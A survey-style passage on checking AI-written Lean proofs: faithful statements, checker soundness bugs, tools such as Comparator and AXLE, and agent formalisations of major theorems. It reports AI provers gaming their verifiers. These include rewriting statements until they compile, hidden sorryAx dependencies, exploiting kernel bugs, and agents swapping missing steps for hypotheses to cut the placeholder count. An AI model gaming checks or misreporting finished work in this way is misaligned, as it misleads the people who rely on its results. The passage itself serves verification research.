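In the original proof that there is a prime above every *n*, the theorem statement uses only notions from Mathlib. `lemma_A` and `lemma_B` occur only in the proof, so the reading list contains just the theorem. The reading list for the version with the hidden premise also contains `Setup`.

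Yanahama and Sannai tried this on 38 main theorems from six projects. For each theorem, they counted the project's own declarations that it depends on in any way, and then counted those that remain on the reading list.

| Project | Average reduction | Declarations left per theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | 99% | 1–2 |
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 96.2% | 5–105 |
| Brownian motion | 94.4% | 2–14 |
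| PhysLib (theoretical physics) | 69.0% | 11–94 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (selected milestones) | 59.8% | 1–16 |
| XMSS (security of digital signatures) | 27.3% | 8–22 |

The size of the reduction depends on whether a result rests mostly on theorems or on definitions. One can state the prime number theorem almost entirely in Mathlib's vocabulary, so nearly all of the hundreds of declarations under it are steps of the proof. A security bound for a signature scheme refers to the scheme, which the project defines in terms of other definitions, and the auditor needs all of them. The same project can contain both kinds of theorem. In the Fermat project, the reduction ranges from 30.4 to 96.8 per cent.

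A low percentage reduction can still leave little to read. No XMSS theorem leaves more than 22 declarations, whereas one of the Carleson theorems leaves 105 after a reduction of 91.2 per cent. Yanahama and Sannai didn't measure how long the reading takes, and a single definition can take longer to understand than ten others. Their method also treats Mathlib as correct and leaves it off the list, so an auditor who has forgotten that Mathlib defines 1/0 as 0 won't find that definition there.

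### How often are formal statements unfaithful?

Even experts make many mistakes when they formalise problems. The benchmark miniF2F and the undergraduate-level ProofNet pair informal problems with formal statements written by people. In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had experts compare the formal statements with the informal problems. The experts found errors of meaning in 16.4 per cent of the miniF2F statements and 38.5 per cent of those in ProofNet.

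These rates depend heavily on what counts as an error. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, corrected more than 300 of the 488 problems in miniF2F, because they also counted statements that made a problem easier than the original as errors. Sixteen of the 488 problems were impossible to prove as written.

The experts' labels are not entirely reliable either. *Fyan* (2026) reports a comparison of two automatic judges on 300 pairs from Chen and colleagues' data. Under the original labels, only the simpler judge was right on 45 pairs, and only the other judge was right on 22. After the labels were rechecked, those counts became 24 and 43. *FormalRx* (2026) notes that experts often disagree about what counts as a mismatch.

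Research problems in *Formal Conjectures* have been reviewed more carefully, but an audit of 100 statements still found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning without becoming easier, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. Across the whole collection, contributors have fixed 291 such errors. About 48 per cent misrepresented the source, for instance with a wrong quantifier or a missing hypothesis, and 35 per cent came from misunderstanding how Lean represents numbers or operations. In 39 cases, the source itself left something unstated or contained an error.

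The most informative recent figures on machine translation come from Zhang and colleagues, who used 227 statements from four university textbooks. They accepted a translation if Lean compiled it and two AI models each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. A GPT-5.2 agent that could search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages produced 198 translations that compiled, but only 131 were accepted. Human reviewers checked the other 67 and confirmed that 54 were wrong, so at least 27 per cent of the translations that compiled were unfaithful.

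Lean's error messages contributed to this. When GPT-5.2 had no tools, 54 of its translations compiled, and 9 of those failed the faithfulness test. With Lean's feedback alone, 203 compiled and 76 of those failed. The model revised its code until it compiled, and sometimes the result no longer stated the original theorem. These failures are probably careless more often than deliberate. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems and found no evidence of systematic, deliberate exploitation.

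Newer models do far better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled in 94.3 and 96.0 per cent of cases, respectively. GPT-5.2, the only judge, rejected 54 of the translations, but a closer review by two models classified only four of the rejections as real errors. These errors make up 0.5 per cent of the compiled translations for GPT-6 Astra and 1.4 per cent for Opus 5.5. Both figures are lower limits, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Opus 5.5 was also one of the two reviewers, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, unfaithful translations of textbook statements seem much less common than a year earlier. Research papers are a harder test because they often define their own concepts.

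### ProofGate and automatic scores

If people can't read every statement, a program could at least pick out the suspicious ones. ProofGate, from Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, combines four checks on a published proof:

- It reads the axiom report.
- It searches the proof for forbidden tactics.
- It looks for a counterexample to the statement.
- It scores how well the formal statement matches the informal one.

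The first two checks concern the proof and have clear answers. Yang and colleagues applied ProofGate to the released miniF2F proofs of three AI provers. None of the 438 proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 or the 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B contained a `sorry`, but 11 of the Kimina proofs relied on native computation. The "released proofs" of Goedel-Prover-V2 were the benchmark's own statements, each followed by `sorry`, so there were no proofs to audit.

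The fourth check estimated that 15.2 per cent of the miniF2F test statements that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had proved were misaligned with the informal problems. Yang and colleagues point out that this is only 1.2 percentage points below the experts' 16.4 per cent.

That agreement is weak evidence, because a program that flagged 15 per cent of the statements at random would also match the experts' total. One has to know whether the program being tested flags the same statements as the experts. The experts' figure also covers all of miniF2F and comes from the labels that *Fyan* rechecked.

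ProofGate's score follows the approach of an earlier system. *FormalAlign* (2024) compared that system with four Lean experts on 80 pairs, about half of them faithful. The system was right on 65 per cent and the experts on 79.6 per cent on average, while random guessing would get about half. The experts took around three hours each and agreed with one another only moderately; the system took less than two minutes. A score of this quality can help decide what to read first, but it can't certify that a statement is faithful.

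Language models make better judges, though an older one was far too lenient. Ospanov and colleagues found that the automatic judge used to evaluate the translation system Herald accepted 97.5 per cent of its miniF2F test translations, while human reviewers accepted 62.7 per cent. The models that Venturim and colleagues tested on 98 definitions and theorems from three research projects were correct about 92 per cent of the time. When Gemini 3.8 Flash reported that a result was fully formalised, it was wrong 17.9 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognised only about half of the results that were fully formalised. There were only seven such results, so both figures are rough. An auditor should still prefer a judge that misses some full formalisations, because that means extra reading but doesn't let a wrong statement through.

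The value of a judge's warning also depends on how good the translations are. Suppose a fraction *e* of the translations are unfaithful, and the judge wrongly accepts a fraction *m* of those and wrongly rejects a fraction *f* of the faithful ones. Zhang and colleagues give the share of rejections that are real errors as

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f}.$$

If *m* and *f* are both 10 per cent, 79 per cent of the rejections are real errors when 30 per cent of the translations are wrong. When only 1 per cent of the translations are wrong, that share falls to 8 per cent. As translators improve, auditors who rely on the same judge will spend more of their time on false alarms.

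Using more models as judges helps less than it seems to, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *M2F* (2026), on the machine formalisation of whole textbooks, therefore uses models only to sort statements and has a person compare each target theorem with the source.

### Testing a statement inside Lean

Lean can also prove further facts about a formal statement, and some of these reveal mistakes.

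The simplest test is to try to prove the negation. If this succeeds, either the translation is wrong or the informal theorem is false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote a program that searches for counterexamples, and it refuted 79 statements in 13 versions of five benchmarks, some of which overlap. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly use DeepMind's AlphaProof to try to prove and disprove each problem, and the results mostly expose faulty statements. A surprisingly easy proof is also a warning. Erdős problem 728, for example, was trivial as stated because the source had left out an upper bound.

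This test can't catch a statement that is too weak, because a weak statement is usually true. It also can't catch a statement whose hypotheses are impossible to satisfy. To check for that, an auditor can ask the prover to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone or, better, to find an object that satisfies them all. Trying a polynomial with odd coefficients, such as *x* + 1, would have exposed the faulty definition. If the prover finds neither a contradiction nor an example, the auditor still doesn't know whether the hypotheses can be satisfied.

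Proving known consequences is a natural extension of this. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* accompany new definitions with small theorems that should hold if the definition is right, and these test and supporting lemmas make up 36.4 per cent of the collection. They can give false confidence. Suppose somebody defines a prime like this:

```lean
def IsPrime' (p : ℕ) : Prop := 1 < p ∧ p ∣ 2 ^ p - 2
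```

Every prime satisfies this definition, by a theorem of Fermat. The smallest other number that satisfies it is 341, which is 11 × 31, so testing every number up to 340 would not reveal the error.

General theorems make stronger tests than individual values. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) checks a translated theorem against a set of auxiliary theorems, some of which it should imply and some of which should imply it. The verdicts matched those of experts in 98.8 per cent of cases. The method requires a suitable set of auxiliary theorems for each statement, already formalised correctly.

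Another option is to prove that the statement is equivalent to a second, independent formalisation. An attempt to prove that `IsPrime' p` holds exactly when `p.Prime` does would fail, because the two differ at 341. But the search for such a proof often fails even when both versions are right. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove equivalence for 183 pairs of accepted translations of the same theorem. Lean verified the equivalence of 113 pairs, and the rest remained undecided.

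A successful proof can also be worthless. Any two true statements are logically equivalent, so once the theorem about primes has a proof, Lean accepts this:

```lean
example : 2 + 2 = 4 ↔ ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ p.Prime :=
  ⟨fun _ => prime_above, fun _ => rfl⟩
```

Here `prime_above` is the original theorem, without the hidden premise. Each half of the proof proves its conclusion from scratch, without using the statement it may assume. An equivalence proof is evidence that the two statements mean the same thing only if it derives each from the other. *SemantEq* (2026) therefore audits the equivalence proof as well. Its program reads the proof term, limits which other facts the proof may use, and checks that the assumed statement is used in every branch. Even if the proof passes, the two formalisations may still share a mistake if one model wrote both.

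The last remedy is to avoid new definitions and use those in Mathlib, which many people have reviewed and used. An error is much less likely to survive in `Nat.Prime`, which many theorems depend on, than in a definition written last week. But an author can still choose the wrong library definition. One problem in *Formal Conjectures* concerns dividing a group, a set with a multiplication, into separate pieces that together contain every element. The first version used Mathlib's general notion of a partition, which for subgroups requires only that the pieces *generate* the whole group by multiplication, so they could leave elements out.

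Mathlib also lacks many concepts that research problems need. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion among Lean users started by Rute (2025), Joseph Myers said that a new definition may need further lemmas to justify it before it is fit for the library. Timothy Chow added that a claimed proof of a famous conjecture is considerably easier to check than one of an obscure lemma in a preprint.

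For a famous problem, people can write and review the formal statement before anyone has a proof, so the prover cannot adjust it. Elliot Glazer observed in the same discussion that this had already happened with the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations also uses the statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, with changes only to technical details such as imports and notation. A program can then compare the two versions. Most lemmas in a machine-written paper have no such statement, so the auditor has to start from the prose.

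## How far can the checker be trusted with machine-written input?

A faithful statement doesn't help if the checker accepts a bad proof of it. A soundness bug is an error in a checker that lets it accept a proof of something false. In 2026, AI-assisted work exposed soundness bugs in Lean and Rocq, one of which let through a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Developers have fixed these bugs.

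Mathematicians writing ordinary proofs are unlikely to run into such a bug. An AI prover is more likely to, because it makes a huge number of attempts and its training rewards whatever the checker accepts. It can learn to use a bug without intending to cheat. Lean's manual therefore groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends stronger checks for both. Mark Adams's rule for auditing Flyspeck was also to assume malicious intent.

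### Six layers of checking

The table lists the available checks from the weakest to the strongest. Each one adds to the protection of those above it.

| Check | What it adds | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the file | The theorem's own proof has no visible gap. | The imported files are complete and honest. |
| Read the axiom report | Nothing beneath the theorem uses `sorry` or an unexpected axiom. | Every theorem in Lean's memory went through the kernel. |
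| Replay in the kernel | No theorem bypassed the kernel. | The compiled files are well formed, and building them did no damage. |
| Export to inert data | The proof can't run code during the final check. | The exporter works, and the build could not interfere with it. |
| Compare with a trusted statement | The proof is of the theorem the auditor asked for. | The trusted statement is right. |
| Run independent checkers | A bug in one kernel is no longer enough. | At least one of the checkers judges this proof correctly. |

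Compiling a Lean file runs its author's code, which weakens all of the first three checks. A tactic is a program and can do whatever other programs can, including changing files on the auditor's computer. According to Lean's manual, once an attacker has compromised the computer, no further check on that computer means anything. The replay tool `lean4checker` also reads Lean's compiled files without validating their format, so a maliciously corrupted file could make it give a wrong result.

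Exporting deals with this second problem. Lean loads a compiled file directly into memory, while an exported file is a list of declarations that a checker reads and rebuilds for itself. This separation proved useful in July 2026, when Patrick Hulin, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found a kernel bug that a malicious program could use only while running in the same process as the kernel. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, the bug did not affect the recommended method of checking untrusted proofs. But exporting did not stop the bug behind the Collatz refutation, which came to light within a week of Hulin's.

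### What one axiom report per proof revealed

Many evaluations of AI provers check only that a proof compiles and that a standard scan finds no `sorry`. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how much difference a second check makes. They ran three provers on four sets of problems in mathematics and physics, then added the `#print axioms` command to every proof that passed the first check and compiled it again.

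Two of the provers passed with no failures. The third, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, had produced PutnamBench proofs that depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`, although the scan had found nothing. The table shows how many of the 659 problems it appeared to solve and how many remained after the audit. In the tree search, the model also proposed intermediate goals, and the system put more effort into those that led to proofs that compiled.

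| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Separate attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Between 31 and 44 per cent of the apparent successes were false. Increasing the number of separate attempts from 32 to 128 produced five more apparent successes but only one more acceptable proof. Counting only apparent successes would therefore greatly overstate the benefit of the extra computing.

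The tree search produced more false successes, but it also produced more acceptable ones, and the share that were false was similar. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the false successes to the search procedure. The PutnamBench figures come from a single run, so small differences between them mean little. The model was known to exploit a flaw in how Lean reported gaps, and on the other three benchmarks the audit removed nothing.

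This is a strong reason to always read the axiom report, which takes one command per theorem. The report would not have caught a program that put an unchecked theorem directly into Lean's memory, because catching that requires a replay.

### Comparator

Lean's developers built Comparator for competitions in which AI systems submit Lean proofs, with feedback from the organisers of the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize. It combines all six checks. The auditor first writes a challenge file containing the statement:

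```lean
import Mathlib

theorem prime_above (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ p.Prime := by sorry
```

The other party supplies a solution file with a theorem of the same name and a complete proof. A short configuration file names the theorem and the permitted axioms:

```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["prime_above"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
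  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

According to the documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, the program then does the following:

1. It compiles the challenge in a sandbox, which limits the files that a program can change.
2. It exports the compiled challenge in a second sandbox.
3. It compiles and exports the solution in the same way.
4. It checks that every declaration used in the challenge's statement is identical in the solution.
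5. It checks that the solution's proof uses only the permitted axioms.
6. It replays the solution through Lean's kernel and, if the auditor has enabled it, through nanoda, a separate checker written in the programming language Rust.

Step 4 compares the definitions used in the two theorems as well as the theorem lines. Suppose the challenge defines "prime" itself, and the solution contains a definition with the same name but an easier condition. The two theorems would look identical, but Comparator would reject the solution because the definitions differ. The solution may add any other definitions and lemmas for use inside the proof, and the auditor need not read them.

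If all the steps succeed, the solution proves the challenge's statement and uses no other axioms, and the kernel has accepted it. This guarantee holds only if the auditor can trust the challenge and everything it imports, and has not already compiled the solution, whose code could have altered the challenge. Compiling the solution by accident is easy, since opening a Lean file in an editor normally does so. The sandbox must also work, which depends on the operating system and the hardware. The kernel must be correct too, or at least one of the two kernels if nanoda is enabled.

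Comparator can't approve proofs that depend on native computation, because a separate checker has no access to Lean's compiler.

It also can't fully judge a challenge that asks for an answer as well as a proof. Suppose the challenge is to determine whether a conjecture is true:

```lean
def answer : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : Conjecture ↔ answer := sorry
```

The auditor wants `answer` to be `True` or `False`, but a solution could define it as `Conjecture`. The proof would then show only that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so Lean requires an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever the solution supplies a definition.

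### AXLE's faster check

Replaying everything is slow, and training a prover can require thousands of checks at once. The company Axiom Math built the online service AXLE for such work. Its `verify_proof` tool compares a proof with a separate statement file and rejects it if it contains `sorry`, a non-standard axiom, a changed statement or code marked as unsafe. To save time, the tool doesn't replay the proof and instead assumes that every declaration Lean has loaded went through the kernel in the normal way.

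*AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Comparator and SafeVerify on 1,000 requests from the service's users. SafeVerify, another strict checker, also replays the proof and compares it with a trusted version of the statement.

| Tool | Median time | Verdict within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AXLE | 0.97 s | 100% |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 s | 99.9% |
| Comparator | 95.7 s | 93.8% |

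AXLE and Comparator agreed on all 938 requests that Comparator finished. SafeVerify disagreed with AXLE on seven of 999. All seven were false alarms, in which SafeVerify rejected the proof because Lean had given private helper lemmas different internal names in the two files.

The perfect agreement is of limited reassurance because both tools rejected 880 of the 938 proofs and accepted only 58. An auditor mainly wants to know how often AXLE accepts a proof that a stricter tool would reject, and only the 58 accepted proofs help answer that. If they are a random sample, finding no false acceptance among them is still compatible with a true rate of about 5 per cent.

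Xin and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could deliberately write a proof that passes AXLE but fails the stricter tools. They consider this a reasonable tradeoff for speed when the users are cooperative. But even if the person training a model is cooperative, the model may learn to exploit any gap in the check. Xin and colleagues also warn that a weak verifier would teach a model to game its reward. A sensible compromise is to use AXLE while searching for or training on proofs, recheck a random sample with Comparator, and run Comparator on any result intended for publication.

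### When two checkers make the same mistake

A second checker helps because a false proof must get past both. If each had a one in a thousand chance of accepting a particular bad proof, and their errors were independent, the chance of both accepting it would be one in a million. But errors can coincide for several reasons.

Some checkers share code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes Carneiro's checker as derived directly from the official kernel, and therefore likely to share some of its bugs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* lists a modified copy of nanoda. By contrast, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a checker written from scratch, which recalculates some information that other checkers could take from the exported file.

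Separately written programs can also contain the same mistake, especially where the rules are subtle. In September 2026, Lean (2026) announced fixes for three soundness bugs that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. Nanoda rejected the false proofs that used the first bug but accepted the one that used the second, which Lean's developers believe lean4lean would have rejected. The third bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while a Lean program runs, so it could affect only checkers built on that runtime. These include lean4lean, which is written in Lean, but not Nanoda. An auditor who wanted protection against all three bugs would have needed more than one extra checker, preferably with different code and written in different languages.

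Lean (2026) explains that a single proof can exploit a bug in the official kernel and a different bug in the second checker. Nanoda didn't have the kernel bug that let the Collatz refutation through, but it accepted the refutation anyway. The one-in-a-million calculation doesn't apply to a person or AI system that is looking for such a combination. An extra checker makes the search harder, but an out-of-date one may make it only slightly harder. According to Leonardo de Moura's account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (skybrian), Lean's developers fixed the official kernel within an hour of the report. A fix for nanoda's bug was also available, and they urged users to install both.

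### The Lean Kernel Arena

Breitner counted five separate checkers in the arena in February 2026. By late November it had 36 entries, written in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX.

Lean Kernel Arena tests checkers on 150 valid proofs, 97 invalid ones and 30 corner cases for which either answer is acceptable. A checker may also decline a test, for instance because it doesn't support some feature of Lean. Checkers are ranked first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject, and then by speed. This ordering suits an auditor, for whom accepting an invalid proof is worse than wasting time on a valid one that was rejected.

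Eleven entries gave the right answer on all 247 valid and invalid proofs, although they include two versions each of two programs. Running all eleven on Mathlib, one after another, would take about three hours. Nine entries accepted at least one invalid proof. One of these, rpylean, accepted four but checks Mathlib in 96 seconds, so speed on a large correct library is little evidence that a checker is sound.

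A checker can also reject valid input. Lean4lean rejects seven valid tests, including a 1.5 GB file named `navier-stokes-euler`, which the official kernel and nanoda both accept. When checkers disagree, an auditor has to find out which one is wrong before drawing a conclusion about the proof.

A perfect score means a checker avoids the mistakes that people have thought to test for. The official kernel has a perfect score now, but it had soundness bugs a few months earlier. The collection is getting better as it grows. An earlier results page for sonanoda lists only 49 invalid tests, about half the present number.

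### Proving that a checker is correct

Testing can never cover every possible proof, so some researchers try to prove that the checker itself is correct. Carneiro set out in 2023 the two theorems that one would want for Lean:

- Everything that the kernel accepts follows from the rules of Lean's type theory.
- Those rules have a model in ordinary set theory with some additional assumptions about very large sets, so they can't prove a contradiction.

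Carneiro was more worried about the first theorem than the second, because the first is about a large program rather than mathematics, and a large program leaves plenty of room for trivial errors. The bugs of 2026 suggest that he was right.

The Lean4Lean project aims to prove both in Lean. Carneiro's 2026 paper reports a complete checker that can handle all of Mathlib, a formal description of the type theory, some theorems about it, and a proof that parts of the kernel are correct. The work has uncovered one soundness bug, but the partial proof doesn't guarantee that the whole kernel is sound.

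In *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq*, Sozeau, Forster and colleagues (2024) proved that their checker for Rocq accepts exactly what a formal specification of Rocq's theory allows. Unlike the official checker, theirs leaves out modules, template polymorphism, and the rule that identifies a function *f* with the function that takes *x* to *f*(*x*). The proof also assumes that the specification is sound. No one can remove that assumption from within Rocq because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Sozeau and colleagues describe the gain as replacing a trusted code base with a trusted theory base.

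Two newer checkers for Lean, con-leche and con-ron, also come with correctness proofs, which have the same limit. A proof in Lean can show that a checker follows Lean's rules, but it can't show that the rules are consistent without assuming their consistency or something stronger. In the arena, neither checker gave a wrong answer. Each gave no verdict on three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones, including an 863 MB file that the official kernel accepts. Con-leche checks Mathlib in 17 minutes and con-ron in 9.6, both faster than the official kernel, so a correctness proof need not make a checker slow.

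Such a proof may still not cover all the software the checker depends on. Con-leche is written in Lean, so it depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, and one of the September bugs was in the runtime. Lean also uses an outside library, GMP, for arithmetic with large numbers, and now requires version 6.3.0 or later because bugs in earlier versions could cause wrong results in rare cases. To rely on a verified checker, an auditor needs to know whether its proof covers the source code or the program that runs.

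### How often do kernels fail?

Sozeau and colleagues report that developers have found, on average, one critical bug a year in Rocq. They consider the underlying theory very reliable and attribute the bugs to the complexity of the program, in which many parts depend on unwritten assumptions that a later change can break.

Isabelle has no comparable annual figure, but it has had soundness bugs too. In an exchange with Schmalz on the Isabelle mailing list, another contributor noted that most or perhaps all HOL-family systems had at some stage had problems with delicate operations such as substitution. Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, replied that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, wrong axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. His experience fits the high error rates for formal statements. The Collatz refutation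 is an exception, since there was no proof without the kernel bug.

Lean 3 had no reported soundness bugs in its kernel, according to Broekhoff (2025), citing Carneiro. But between late July and mid-September 2026, Lean 4's developers fixed at least five soundness bugs, including the one in the runtime. Part of the reason may be that Lean 4's kernel has more features. These counts also depend on how hard people looked for bugs, and AI systems have made looking much easier. Rocq's long-term average may therefore be a poor guide to how many bugs an AI-assisted search would find in any of these systems.

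### A smaller logic or more kernels?

Paulson and de Moura draw different lessons from this. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post about the Collatz case on his blog Machine Logic, Paulson concedes that a "new and monstrous bug" in Isabelle could turn up tomorrow. But, as his title suggests, the systems differ in how much they put in the kernel. The Collatz bug was in the part of Lean's kernel that handles inductive types, which are types built from a list of basic cases, as the natural numbers are built from zero and "the next number after". HOL Light and Isabelle have a simpler logic and construct such types outside the kernel, where a bug, like a bug in a tactic, can't lead to a false theorem.

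Lean's logic allows types that depend on values, such as the type of lists of length *n*, and Mathlib uses them throughout. Moving Mathlib to a simpler logic without such types would be an enormous job, and many statements would become more awkward to write, which could lead to more unfaithful ones.

De Moura's answer is to keep Lean's logic and have many programs check the proofs written in it. After the Collatz case, Lean's developers promised more independent kernels, more testing and more hardening. Hardening means adding checks that should be unnecessary. For example, the kernel now checks the types of the induction rules it generates. Existing proofs benefit from these changes without being rewritten. But every new kernel has to implement the same complicated rules, so different kernels may have bugs in the same places.

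A smaller kernel is likely to have fewer bugs, and using several kernels reduces the chance that any one bug matters, so an auditor could reasonably want both. At present, each community has mainly one of the two. Isabelle has the smaller logic, but by default it doesn't keep proofs that a second program could check. Lean does keep them, and it now has so many checkers that there is little reason to run only one on a machine-written proof.

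## What did machine formalisations of known proofs reveal?

In 2026, AI agents formalised several well-known published proofs. They followed the plan of each published proof and wrote the Lean statements and subproofs themselves. Few people doubted the theorems, so the most useful findings are about mistakes in the published arguments and in the Lean code the agents wrote along the way.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

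Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any whole number *n* above 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, and Wiles spent a year trying to fix it, first alone and then with Richard Taylor. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete formal proof.

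The agents followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's argument. A solution to Fermat's equation would produce a strange elliptic curve called a Frey curve. Wiles's method shows that this curve corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric kind of function. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then leads to a modular form that cannot exist. According to a passage quoted on Hacker News, the starting point is the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, and the agents also had to formalise parts of Barry Mazur's work.

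Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, directed dozens of Claude agents. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state, although about 7 per cent of the final proof's non-boilerplate lines come from that period. The work succeeded after Peng switched to Prove2Me, a platform Peng had built with collaborators at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia research group that helped build it, describes it as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Agents used the tree to decide what to prove next. Prove2Me also kept statements and proofs in separate files and stored a plain-language description of each statement, so that agents could find and reuse it.

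The run lasted from 7 to 17 August, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. Peng's mathematical input consisted of occasional instructions, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

Lean accepted the finished proof, the axiom report lists only the three standard axioms, and a comparator confirmed that the theorem matches the statement already in Mathlib. That statement uses only natural numbers, addition and powers, so an auditor can read it in a minute and doesn't need to check how the agents defined an elliptic curve or a modular form.

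The definitions matter to anyone who wants to reuse the intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard, who started a project in 2024 to formalise a more modern proof, thinks such output is now "robust enough to be built upon". The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard has a five-year grant for the project and says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

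Anthropic's announcement lists no errors in the published proof. This is only weak evidence that the proof has none, since agents can correct faulty steps without reporting them.

### Theorems that take longer to state

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The human proof of the theorem that classifies them is about 15,000 pages long, though some people put it closer to 10,000. According to Scientific American, the proof is spread across hundreds of journal articles by more than 100 authors.

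Axiom Math announced a complete Lean proof of the Enormous Theorem in October 2026, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, finished it in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The more serious errors must have been repairable, since the formal proof is complete.

Auditing this statement is much more work than auditing Fermat's. The statement is that every finite simple group is on a list of families and exceptional cases, and the auditor has to check the definition of each entry. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, van Doorn (2019) wrote only the statement in Lean, using an axiom called `omitted` in place of missing proofs. The 26 exceptional cases are called sporadic groups, and van Doorn defined most of them by a presentation, which is a set of generators and the equations they satisfy.

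If a mistyped equation defined the wrong group, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and no proof of it could pass the kernel. But if the definition of a family were too broad, the theorem would be weaker but still true and provable, so the kernel could accept a proof despite the error.

In November 2026 Axiom announced that it had also formalised the Stacks Project, an online reference work centred on algebraic geometry. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that about 7,654 pages became 16 million lines of Lean. The staff imposed a loose hierarchy in which the agents found their own tasks, and one of the company's Lean experts initially taught the agents a sense of good style. A reference work has no final theorem from which an auditor can trace the definitions that matter, so anyone who relies on one of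 its results has to check the definitions used in that result.

### Sphere packing and the people who wrote the plan

In 2016, Maryna Viazovska proved which arrangement of equal balls is densest in eight dimensions. She and Sidharth Hariharan began discussing a formalisation of the proof in 2023. In June 2025, they and their colleagues launched a website that divided the proof into small tasks for members of the Lean community to reserve, according to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*.

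In autumn 2025 the company Math, Inc. told the group that it had formalised some smaller parts, and then stopped communicating. Its AI system, Gauss, later produced the entire eight-dimensional proof. In the Lean community's Zulip chat, Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. said that Gauss took five days to reach a proof with no placeholders. Chris Birkbeck, from the human project, noted that earlier versions also proved results that the main theorem did not need. The group had left these in the blueprint as interesting corollaries, so Gauss was evidently following the blueprint.

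The group had planned to base an undergraduate thesis on part of the formalisation. Hariharan told Scientific American that they were "to say the least, very surprised", and Poiroux admitted that the company had not fully considered the consequences. The group and the company now work together.

Math, Inc. gave Gauss only the paper for the 24-dimensional version of the theorem, and Gauss produced about 120,000 lines of Lean. A system that can do this no longer needs people to divide the proof into tasks. But the people who write such plans are also among those best able to judge whether the finished code follows them. If they stop writing plans because a company may finish the formalisation first, audits could lose some of their best reviewers.

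### A theorem behind MIP\*=RE

The best record of what goes wrong during a formalisation comes from quantum complexity theory. In an interactive proof, a referee questions powerful but untrusted provers. The theorem MIP\*=RE concerns two provers who share quantum entanglement but cannot communicate. It implies that if a program eventually stops, they can convince a referee with limited computing power that it does.

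Part of the proof relies on the low individual-degree test, in which the referee checks whether the provers' answers come from a single polynomial. For example, the referee picks a random line and a point on it. One prover gives a polynomial for the whole line, the other gives a value at the point, and the referee accepts if the two answers agree. The soundness theorem states that provers who usually pass must be answering approximately according to one polynomial. This theorem was worth checking because mathematicians had introduced the test to replace an earlier one whose published analysis had a gap, which affected the original proof of MIP\*=RE and several other results.

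*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 63-day formalisation in which agents wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean. People and agents organised the original paper's claims into a blueprint. Agents then split the claims into smaller tasks and proved them, and other agents compared each proposed change with the original paper. People set the objectives, decided what to do when the Lean code and the original paper disagreed, and reviewed the final theorem.

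At first, a task counted as finished when its theorem compiled. By 29 April 2026 only one explicit placeholder remained, on the main theorem, but 114 of the blueprint's 283 target declarations were not fully formalised. Agents had replaced some missing steps with hypotheses, which reduced the number of placeholders without supplying the missing mathematics.

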